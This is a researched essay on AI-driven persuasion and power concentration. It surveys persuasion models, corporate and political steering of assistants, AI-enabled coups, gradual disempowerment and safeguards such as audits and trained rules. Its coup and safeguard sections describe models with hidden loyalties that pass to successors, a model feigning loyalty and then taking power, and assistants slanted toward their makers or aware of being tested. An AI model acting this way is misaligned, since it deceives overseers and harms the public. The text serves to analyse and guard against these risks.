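This qualifies Kunievsky's conclusion that cheaper persuasion speeds up polarization. The proof assumes that the cost of today's move falls while the future value of a divided public stays fixed. In the example, both fall together, so the elite stops at 67% for every *k* below 23. Kunievsky's numerical solutions for long horizons do support the conclusion, because in them elites with cheaper persuasion intervene across a wider range of opinion and move faster toward an even split.

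The result also depends on the elite's patience. With a discount factor of 0.5 and *k* = 5, the elite would stop at 70% and gain only 0.016. Better forecasting can give an elite more or less reason to divide people. It has less reason if it is confident it will want the same policy next year, and more if it expects unusual circumstances to end soon.

### Two rival elites

Kunievsky then lets two elites, A and B, take turns in power. They always want opposite policies and face the same costs. B will overturn a majority if that costs less than *H*, which is true whenever support is within *Δ* of one half, where *c*(*Δ*) = *H*. An even split now helps the rival as well. A may therefore prefer to move support just far enough from one half that B won't overturn the majority, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". The lock is only partial because circumstances may change so that B agrees with the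 existing majority and A doesn't.

With *k* = 25, *Δ* is 0.2, so 75% support is safe from B and A leaves it there. With *k* = 5, *Δ* is about 0.45, and B could overturn any majority smaller than 95%. If A leaves support at 75%, it gets nothing next period. Raising support to 95% costs 0.19 and secures a future gain worth 0.45, a net benefit of 0.26. A therefore raises support to 95%, whereas without a rival it would have lowered support to 67%.

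When *k* is below 4, B can sway even a unanimous public. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, very cheap persuasion brings opinion back to an even split, because neither elite can keep the other out and each wants to win people over cheaply when its turn comes. Competing elites therefore still try to shape public opinion, but competition changes which kind of public they try to create.

### How well the assumptions hold

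The model assumes that the elite can pick a level of support, pay for it, and have opinion stay there until someone moves it again. Real operators have much less control. Hidden steering had little effect in the eight-week field experiment, and the larger effects of single conversations mostly faded within months. Fading is a serious problem for this theory because the elite divides people now to benefit later. If only 40% of a shift survived until the next period, the gain in the example with *k* = 5 would fall from 0.044 to 0.009.

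Polarization in the model means an even split on one yes-or-no question. People can divide evenly over a rent cap without disliking each other. Voters also choose parties that offer many policies at once, so an elite that split the public on one question might lose a majority it needed on another. Kunievsky acknowledges that the model leaves out the harms of a divided society, including political violence. Some of those harms would also affect the elite.

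The model leaves out the resentment people can feel at being persuaded. In March 2024, TikTok urged its American users to call Congress and "stop a TikTok shutdown", because a bill would force its Chinese parent company to sell the app or face a ban. The House China Select Committee (2024) called the message deceptive, since the bill allowed a sale. *TikTok floods Congress with complaints over a potential ban* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that offices received hundreds of calls or more, but that a sponsor of the bill said the campaign demonstrated why so many members had voted to advance it. The bill became law the next month.

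Such campaigns don't always backfire. In 2015 Uber added a fake wait-time display to its app to show New Yorkers what a proposed limit on drivers would do, and the city shelved the limit that summer. Facebook, Google and Netflix have also put lobbying messages in their apps, according to Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam*. People might react more angrily to a secret campaign than to these open appeals. Fear of exposure already affects how people use AI in politics. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative Propaganda* that creators of political content in India often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

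Kunievsky's model also leaves out independent media, and only the elite in power can move opinion. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) instead models a regime and an opposition that both send propaganda. The opposition sends more as the benefit rises relative to the cost, so cheaper persuasion would help both sides. Evidence from newspapers suggests that leaving out independent media matters less under authoritarian rule. According to *Media Ownership and News Coverage of International Conflict*, sharing an owner affects newspapers' coverage more in countries without a free press, while market pressure matters more in countries that have one. Kunievsky's model is therefore a better guide to a state that controls its media than to a country with several competing assistants and a free press.

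### Polarization without a plan

If AI divided the public, that would be poor evidence that an elite had planned it. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and the user's contentment. It tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe. Users who understand this can discount the tilt, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who underestimate it mistake agreement for information, and their factual beliefs drift apart along political lines. The distortion does the most harm when people's hopes and beliefs differ, as with a tenant who wants a rent cap to work but suspects that it won't.

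*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that chatbots could significantly reduce polarization in two experiments with representative American samples. Cheap persuasion could therefore increase or reduce polarization, depending on what its operators want.

### Avoiding regulation

AI companies and their executives already spend heavily to influence who makes the laws that affect them. Much of this money goes through super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public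 First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed campaign finance records and found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on one Democratic primary in New York, for and against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks cut back as the public grew angrier about data centres and threats to jobs. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

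This spending shows that friendly laws are worth tens of millions of dollars to the industry. The spending's poor results could tempt an operator to secretly steer opinion instead, but a company that voters already distrust would suffer more if the steering were exposed.

Companies can often get the law they want without changing public opinion. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products. The companies need to convince only a few legislators, and most of those legislators' voters will never read the bill.

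### Mergers and a company's reputation

A company seeking approval for a merger would like the public, especially regulators and journalists, to think well of the deal. Some American newspaper owners had a similar interest in 1996, when Congress loosened the limits on how many television stations one company could own. Gilens and Hertzman (2000), in *Corporate ownership and news bias*, found substantial differences in coverage between newspapers whose owners stood to gain from the change and those whose owners did not. The same law gave broadcasters free use of airwaves worth $11 billion to $70 billion. Snider and Page, in *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?*, concluded that media owners' economic interests had affected news coverage of this too, but warned against generalizing from a case with such high stakes.

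In Gentzkow and Shapiro's *What Drives Media Slant?*, by contrast, readers' preferences explained about 20% of the variation in political slant among American daily newspapers, and the owner's identity far less. These results are compatible if owners mostly leave politics to the market and intervene when their own income is at stake. An AI operator might do the same, since few people would notice if an assistant described one merger too favorably.

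Some assistants already describe their makers more favourably than other companies. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories and had other models score how favourable the answers were. Finke and Casper then measured whether each company's models were more favourable about its own scandals than about other companies', allowing for how damaging each story was and how positive each model was in general. A score of 1 would mean complete loyalty and 0 none. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They detected no such bias in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

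Finke and Casper do not know what caused the bias. A company might have trained its models to protect it, or the models might have learned to do so from employees' writing in the training data. They might also have developed an unintended goal of protecting their maker. The newest models were the least biased, possibly because they were better at recognizing when they were being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that Gemini gave a lower probability that language models would lead to human-level AI when the post it was judging tagged Google than when it tagged another company. This result is hard to explain by corporate self-interest.

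The intent is clear in one case. xAI's head of engineering said someone had changed Grok's system prompt to exclude sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

### Pleasing a government and promoting an owner's politics

That instruction protected a president as well as the company's owner. Governments award contracts, review mergers and open investigations, so an operator can benefit from pleasing a government even if it doesn't share the government's views and officials never ask. An executive who watched the Pentagon cut off Anthropic might soften an assistant's answers about a minister as a precaution. Investigators would find no order from the government, because officials never gave one. The company might also reverse the slant after the next election.

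Some owners have political aims. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the wealthy could fund AI models as political investments, as they already do with newspapers. A backer could subsidize an assistant to make it cheaper than its rivals, which would attract users whatever their politics.

### Selling products

The most ordinary reason for operators to steer people is commercial. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and was earning $1 billion a year from them, at an annualized rate, by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which was available in 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The August revenue rate is still less than a dollar a year for each weekly user, so the company has a strong incentive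 to make advertising more effective.

An assistant can sell much more by recommending products itself than by showing ads beside its answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share of people who chose one |
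|---|---|
| Listed first in a search engine | 22.4% |
| Listed first by a chatbot, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Recommended by a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Recommended by a chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The effect came from the persuasion itself, since a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did little better than the search engine. There was also little backlash when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, but the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points after the disclosure in the groups with a persuasive chatbot.

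An operator that built such a system for advertisers could use it to support a political candidate by changing the list of things it promotes. The system would probably work less well on voters, because most people care more about their vote than about which unfamiliar book they get for free.

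## How could control of AI become lasting political power?

An elite that wins a vote by slanting an AI assistant's answers can still lose the next one. It could stay in power for decades only if voters, officials, workers and soldiers could not remove it, even after noticing what it was doing. Some researchers think this could happen if AI did the work rulers have always needed other people to do.

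### Why rulers need cooperation

A ruler who wants to break up a protest needs police, clerks to pay them and taxpayers to fund their wages. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. States also paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. The paper suggests that this dependence on people may protect citizens more than elections do.

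Large projects need many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. If AI could do most of that work, a few people could carry out projects that most of the public would refuse to help with.

Such a project would also be easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who has to know about an illegal plan has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The plan stays secret with probability 0.95ⁿ, where *n* is the number of people who know. That is 0.6% for 100 people and 77% for five. Real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, so these numbers only illustrate how much easier secrecy becomes when fewer people are needed.

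No current AI could replace a state's workforce. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy, and can control robots that replace soldiers. Many researchers and industry leaders think such AI could plausibly arrive within five to ten years, according to the report, though robotics in particular still needs significant progress. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, so the two accounts are not independent.

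### Seizing power by force

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, almost none of them in mature democracies. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most support whoever they expect to win. The plotters therefore try to convince the whole army that they have already won. They occupy a radio station, announce that the generals support them and rely on nobody daring to contradict them.

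A simple model shows why a minority can succeed in a coup. Let *L* be what a soldier loses by ending up on the losing side, *b* the value the soldier places on defending the constitution, and *p* the soldier's estimate of the coup's chance of success. Resisting is worth *b* − *pL*, and going along is worth −(1 − *p*)*L*, so the soldier resists only if *p* is below ½(1 + *b*/*L*). If *b* is 40% of *L*, even soldiers who prefer the old government go along once they think the coup is more than 70% likely to succeed. Each soldier who goes along makes the others think success is more likely.

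In a country like the United States, soldiers highly value the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same, so coup plotters can hardly get started. Elected leaders have had more success removing the checks on their own power step by step, as in Venezuela, but they need supporters to carry out each step. Even successful plotters need the rest of society's cooperation afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power after much of the country stopped cooperating.

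With AI, a coup could take the following course:

1. Developers build AI that can do the work of soldiers.
2. Armed forces deploy it widely.
3. One person or a small group gains control of enough of these systems.
4. The systems act on that group's orders, and nobody with enough force intervenes.

The simplest way to gain control is to have AI systems openly obey one leader. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to ask for obedient robots, and Davidson thinks current US law might allow it. A problem would arise if an order conflicted with the law and nobody had settled which the robots should follow. Robots built to obey one person would carry out illegal orders that human soldiers could refuse.

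Control could also come from a secret loyalty, where an AI system is secretly disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies the most likely to introduce one, especially if AI has already replaced the engineers who might have objected. Companies use their existing models to help build new ones, so a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors, and eventually to systems that the company sells to the armed forces. If the armed forces inspected only the finished product, they might be doing so years after the loyalty was introduced.

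In experiments, researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought says this deception is basic and easy to discover. Putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing would also be very difficult today. Nobody knows whether detection will keep up as models improve. Inspectors could be at a disadvantage if they had weaker AI than the company or could not see how the company trained the model.

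A few people might instead keep the most capable AI for themselves. Companies may restrict access to dangerous models, even among their own staff, while executives insist on an exemption. With a large enough lead in hacking, these executives could take over existing military systems. Forethought also describes a company secretly manufacturing its own drone army. This seems the least plausible version, because outsiders can see the land, electricity and suppliers that factories need.

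Davidson suggests that plotters could carry out a coup with only 10% of military systems if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Requiring AI to stay out of politics as a precaution could therefore help the plotters.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that armed forces will widely deploy weapons that need no human soldiers. Until they do, plotters must still persuade people, who can refuse. Forethought replies that a war, or fear of one, could push armies to deploy such systems before testing who actually controls them. The race between states described earlier makes that more likely, but generals also have a strong interest in not buying weapons that someone else could turn on their army.

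### Getting rich enough to escape control

A company could also become so rich that governments depended on it. It would first have to automate its own research, then improve its models faster than any rival could. Its AI would replace workers across the economy, and the company would collect much of the income they used to earn. Eventually, restraining the company would threaten a government's own budget.

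AI companies reported quite different progress toward automated research in late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how much coding agents sped up the company's work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs models for users.

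*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development. Some of its researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which few universities or start-ups could afford. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was nevertheless worried enough by the acceleration to call for mandatory safety rules and say he hoped the industry would slow down.

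Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration in the company's AI progress. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But a month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

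AI can do a lot of a company's research without making the research much faster overall. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *k* times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times faster. AI that did half the work instantly would only double the pace, because people would still need as long as before for the other half. If it did 90% instantly, research would go ten times faster, and at 99%, a hundred times. Progress could therefore seem steady for years and then speed up sharply as AI took over the last human tasks. The supply of chips would still limit progress, because AI researchers, like human ones, have to wait for experiments to run.

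The leader would then have to keep its lead. 80,000 Hours describes a company or country "outgrowing the world", or becoming much richer than everyone else combined. Today no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. If the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, a company that started at 1% and doubled its income every year would need about 14 years to reach 99%. A country that started at 25% and grew by 30% a year would need more than 24.

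An attempt to turn control of AI into lasting political power is most likely to fail because rivals catch up. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, and several American companies have models of similar ability. A rival that automated its own research a year after the leader could still catch up, unless the leader had used that year to buy up the chips, win restrictions on competitors or sabotage them.

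A company could become politically powerful with far less than 99% of the world's income. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Most governments rely heavily on taxing their citizens. If workers' taxes supplied 80% of a government's revenue, a strike by half of them would cut revenue by 40% while it lasted. If workers supplied only 10% and AI companies most of the rest, the same strike would cut revenue by 5%. The government would also have less financial reason to keep its people healthy, educated and content.

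Oil states are a partial precedent. Governments that rely on oil income instead of taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Oil income seems to do the most harm where institutions are weak, which suggests that established democracies would have a better chance of taxing AI companies without becoming subservient to them.

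It is also unclear who would hold the power. A government that collects most of its revenue from three companies depends on them, but it can still send police to their data centres. The result might be an alliance of a few executives and officials who need little from the public.

### Losing influence without anyone planning it

Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary people could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it. In their scenario, each company replaces some workers with AI because its competitors are doing so. People then earn less and are less able to strike. Governments use AI in offices, courts and police forces because it is cheaper and other countries are gaining an advantage from it. As governments need fewer citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, they have less reason to listen to citizens.

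Changes in one part of society make changes in other parts harder to resist. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money lobbying against limits on it. If a government taxes these companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but people then depend on the government for their livelihood. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because citizens would have to rely even more on a state that needed them less.

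The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over the direction of the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. In either case, AI systems rather than a human elite might make most of the important decisions, although whoever controlled the systems during the transition would gain a great deal.

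In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described a version that does leave an elite in charge. The US still holds all its elections, but the parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete to offer voters the most generous payments. People are getting richer and do not object. A small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment, and influences what people think about questions such as whether AI deserves rights.

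For this to happen, voters would have to tolerate it for a long time while they could still stop it, which is the hardest part to believe. People notice when they lose their jobs, and AI companies' campaign spending achieved little in the 2026 US elections. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that protected human jobs could fall behind those that did not, so even an alert public might feel it had no choice. Their argument is therefore stronger if governments cannot agree on common limits.

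The paper has little direct evidence, since no society has ever run without human labour. Its predictions are based on oil states, the history of taxation and conscription, and incentives that companies already have. This evidence makes a good case that citizens would lose bargaining power, but it does not show that they would lose all of it, because people also defend their rights through habit, law and a sense of fairness that would remain if they lost their jobs.

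### Keeping people from noticing

Almost everyone would lose from these developments, so people have a shared reason to stop them. Persuasion could keep them from doing so, even if it cannot win power by itself. 80,000 Hours uses the term "epistemic interference" for anything that erodes people's ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests. This includes secrecy about what AI can do, change too fast for people to follow, biased AI advisers and deliberate persuasion campaigns. 80,000 Hours considers epistemic interference the least studied of the dangers in its profile and thinks it probably would not lead to extreme concentration of power on its own.

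The profile illustrates the danger with a fictional company, Apex AI, which automates its research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. Apex later plans to merge with another company, Paradox, and together they would control 60% of the computing power for American AI. The president wants to block the merger, but the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict that blocking it would lead to economic collapse and a Chinese victory. Citizens ask their AI assistants about the merger, but most of these also come from Apex or Paradox and argue for it, and the president's proposal fails with little public attention.

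The advisers in the story only have to make one decision look unwise for a few weeks, without changing anyone's ideology. They mislead both the president and the public, so neither corrects the other. But the story assumes that people have almost no independent advice. Today a voter can ask a competitor's assistant or run an open-weight model, and a president can call an economist. Finke and Casper also found that current models favour their own makers only slightly, if at all.

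The persuasion experiments measured changes in public opinion, but influencing journalists and judges may matter more. Hadshar is especially concerned about how journalists and supreme courts will get their information in 10 or 20 years. An operator that misled a few hundred of these people could delay an investigation or a ruling without affecting the average voter. But journalists and judges are trained to check what they read, so they may be harder to mislead than the participants in the experiments.

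The effects of AI conversations mostly faded within months, which limits their use in elections, but a coup may need people to believe something for only a day. In one of Forethought's fictional examples, most military staff rely on the same AI for advice. Plotters hack it and use it to tell all of them at once that the coup already has broad support. In the soldiers' choice described above, this false advice raises *p* for everyone without changing anyone's loyalty.

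Qureshi asked why people would believe an AI system that praised the powerful. Hadshar replied that people believe much of what they read on the internet, and that events may move too fast for anyone to follow without AI. She accepted that people might stop using AI that was obviously unreliable. A moderately biased assistant could therefore do more harm than an obviously unreliable one, because people would keep using it.

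### Why it might be hard to reverse

Dictatorships have ended in several ways. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that were run differently. Other regimes have fallen because the ruler died, workers went on strike or soldiers refused to shoot.

AI could weaken most of these threats. If machines did the work and the fighting, strikes would do the regime little harm and there would be no human soldiers to switch sides. An AI system might keep carrying out a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. If one regime controlled the whole world, no rival could defeat or outperform it. Hadshar adds that several powerful regimes might instead use AI to enforce a permanent agreement dividing the world's resources among them, though she says it is unclear whether this will be technically possible.

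Making power last longer is much easier than making it permanent. In an invented example, a regime has a 3% chance each year of falling to foreign rivals, a 3% chance of falling to a revolt and a 2% chance of collapsing in a succession struggle. With a total risk of about 8% a year, it would last 12 or 13 years on average. If AI eliminated revolts and succession struggles, the average would rise to about 33 years. The regime would last forever only if it eliminated every risk, including ones nobody had thought of.

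The claim that AI could preserve a dead ruler's wishes is particularly uncertain. The system would have to apply them to situations the ruler never imagined and pass them unchanged to each new model that replaced it. People who ran the data centres might also alter the system. But a regime could do enormous harm without lasting forever. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years.

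### Rivals, courts and AI that obeys no one

Many executives, generals, politicians and foreign governments would fight to stop one company or official from taking control, because they would lose most of what they have. They also have money, lawyers and AI of their own. 80,000 Hours accepts that power might stay distributed because of this resistance, or because automated research produces a smaller lead than expected. Rivals can resist much more effectively while their AI is nearly as good as the leader's, so they have to recognise the danger before one side gets too far ahead.

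Courts can strike down an order to build an army that obeys one person, and they have already ruled on the government's treatment of Anthropic. But judges have no soldiers to enforce their rulings and depend on officials to carry them out. If obedient AI had replaced those officials, they would no longer be there to refuse to break the law. Hadshar also points out that checks and balances developed over centuries to deal with people working at human speed. A court that takes a year to hear a case might rule long after an AI workforce had finished the work in dispute.

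A would-be ruler also runs the risk that the AI will disobey. Forethought acknowledges that a model pretending to be loyal might help with a coup and then take power for itself. Anyone who took this risk seriously would hesitate to give an AI control of an army. Elon Musk has not been able to make Grok reliably share his opinions, and similar unreliability in an AI-controlled army would be far more dangerous to its owner.

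This deterrent works only on people who know about the danger and care about it. An ambitious leader might ignore the danger out of overconfidence or fear that a rival would act first. The deterrent would also weaken as researchers got better at making AI do what its controllers want, because a ruler could then trust AI with more.

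## Which safeguards limit what an operator can do?

An employee acting alone, a company's leaders and a government each need different restraints. The table gives rough judgements of how well the main safeguards restrain each of them.

| Safeguard | One employee | Company leaders | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and logging of every change | Strongly | No | No |
| Published system prompts and behaviour rules | Strongly | Weakly | Weakly |
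| Repeated outside tests | Partly | Partly | Partly, if testers can work freely |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Strongly | Only if auditors have full access | Only if it doesn't control the auditors |
| Protection of whistleblowers | Weakly | Partly | Only with independent courts |
| Rules trained into the model | Partly | Until they retrain it | Until it gets another model |
| Several suppliers of government AI | Partly | Partly | No |
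| Portable memory and easy switching | No | Weakly | No |
| Open-weight models run at home | Strongly | Strongly | Partly |
| Warnings to users | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly |

Many of these safeguards only help people detect steering. Someone still has to act on the information, which is hardest when the steering serves the government. Open-weight models come closest to restraining all three, but few people run them.

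### Approvals, logs and published prompts

A company can require employees to get a colleague's approval for each change to an assistant, and record the changes in a log that those employees cannot edit. If it also publishes the system prompt, users can find changes that colleagues missed. In February 2025, users who could see Grok's prompt found an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI removed it. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and made the change without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Outsiders could not check his account because only xAI had the records.

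Visible prompts can also show what a company's leaders have chosen. When Grok's answers moved to the right in July 2025, the programmer Lucas Hansen traced the shift to a new system prompt, Fortune reports. A business version of Grok that ran without those instructions gave much more neutral answers to the New York Times' questions, according to The Decoder. Most of the slant therefore seems to have come from the prompt and not the weights.

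Leaders who want to hide a slant can put it into post-training instead, or leave some instructions unpublished. The Decoder reports that when Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions, its official prompt contained no instruction to do so and included one to find sources representing all sides. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes instructions, visible through Grok's website, for a romantic companion, a therapist and a character meant to convince users of conspiracy theories.

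### Repeated tests from outside

Researchers can test an assistant without the operator's help by asking it the same questions every day or week and looking for sudden changes. They have to start before a change occurs, because they can't go back and test how the assistant behaved earlier. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for permanent monitoring for this reason. Their system asks about hundreds of topics each week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion pills, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion. The refusal rate returned to normal a week later. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the company chose to change how the assistant responded.

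Unexplained changes seem to be common. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily for four months and found both gradual drift and abrupt shifts, some of which matched no announced update. *Changing Tunes* found that answers from Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models drifted slightly to the right over 36 weeks, often when a new version came out.

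The most detailed recent test, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), used the ordinary chat apps. Twice a day for 30 days, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5. Two configurations gave the same action opposite signs only about 4% of the time, so a real change was easy to see.

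On September 27, 2026, Mistral's scores became milder and its stated confidence fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5. The company had moved the account to a new system, but users saw little more than a renamed option. Claude Opus 5 also became more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. At one setting, the share of actions it scored as having no material effect rose from 2.5% to 14%. Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed since July, and Vasilyev could not find the cause. This shows that an assistant's political judgements can change for days while its published prompt stays the same, though the cause may have had nothing to do with politics.

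Testers can compare several assistants to help tell whether one assistant's answers changed because of its company's decisions or because of the news. Suppose the share of answers opposing rent caps rises from 40% to 55% for one assistant and from 40% to 43% for its rivals. The news may explain 3 points of the 15-point rise, but the other 12 need an explanation specific to that company. Brookings, a think tank, tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much in response to shifts in Washington politics.

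A model's average position can still hide differences in how it answers users with different politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users with different political identities ask six AI systems about abortion and other subjects. On a scale where 10 means abortion should always be legal, Grok 3 and the later Grok 4.3 had similar averages of 5.10 and 4.72, counting refusals as a neutral 5. But when Grok 3 took a position, it roughly agreed with each side, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but no longer agreed with liberals.

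Claude treated people unequally in a different way, which its average did not show. It took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but only 3% of its answers to everyone else. The positions it took with conservatives had no consistent slant, since some were liberal and some conservative.

If an operator steered a random 1% of users, 300 test accounts would have a 95% chance of including at least one steered account (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The test accounts would still miss steering aimed at users with a particular history, such as two years of complaints about a landlord. To detect this, researchers could ask real users to donate their conversations, though this would expose private matters.

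Public exposure also restrains only leaders who care about it. The changes to Grok's politics received wide coverage in 2025, but xAI still restored the instruction to be "politically incorrect" a week after withdrawing it. Exposure would do more harm to a company that markets itself as neutral.

### Audits and whistleblowers

Auditors inside a company can look for things that questioning a model will not reveal, including a secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that auditors who could only question secretly loyal models found almost nothing unless they knew whom the models served, whereas checks of the training data did better. Auditors therefore need access that only the company's leaders, or a law, can give them. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and its training code, and that companies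 protect all three even against senior executives.

Auditors with full access could leak trade secrets, users' conversations or the model's weights, and a company that pays its auditors can replace the strict ones. Several auditors with separate funding would be harder for the company to influence, though each one adds another possible source of leaks.

Employees already have much of this access. In the earlier example, each person who knows about hidden steering has a 5% chance of exposing it, so ten people have a 40% chance between them. Raising each person's chance to 10% increases the total to 65%. Legal protection can raise that chance by making it less risky to speak up, but companies can also make it riskier. In 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and OpenAI dropped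 the practice.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some employees at developers of the most powerful models when they report catastrophic risks. It defines these risks by the number of people killed or seriously injured, or by damage of more than a billion dollars, so hidden political steering would probably not qualify. European Union whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Both laws rely on people noticing a problem, so they don't help if AI has replaced those people.

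### Rules trained into the model

A developer can also train a model to refuse to help with abuses of power. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, highlights a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

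Such a rule could restore part of the check that disappears when AI replaces officials and soldiers. It could also stop a junior employee or a customer from using the model to seize power.

The rule is much less useful against hidden steering. A request to mention the drawbacks of rent caps does not look like a seizure of power, and models in the persuasion experiments almost never refused to argue for the side researchers assigned. A model would have to see the whole campaign to recognize the danger, but it sees only a small part in each conversation.

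Anthropic's leaders can also rewrite the document and train a new model. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this for now, because it is too early to make such an untested document hard to amend. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that the language of constitutions obscures who has the power to shape the model and who is accountable for it. Their objection is strong, because courts and voters can enforce a national constitution against a government, while Anthropic writes, interprets and amends its own. The rule has more force as a public promise, since employees and customers can see when the company breaks it.

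Forethought would extend such rules to the AI systems that help build new models, so that they refused to insert a secret loyalty. A chief executive who wanted one would then need human engineers to insert it, and some of them might reveal it. But a model that refuses too much of its developer's retraining would be harder to correct if its values turned out to be wrong. A narrow rule against hidden loyalties avoids most of that problem because honest retraining does not involve inserting them.

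### Several suppliers for government

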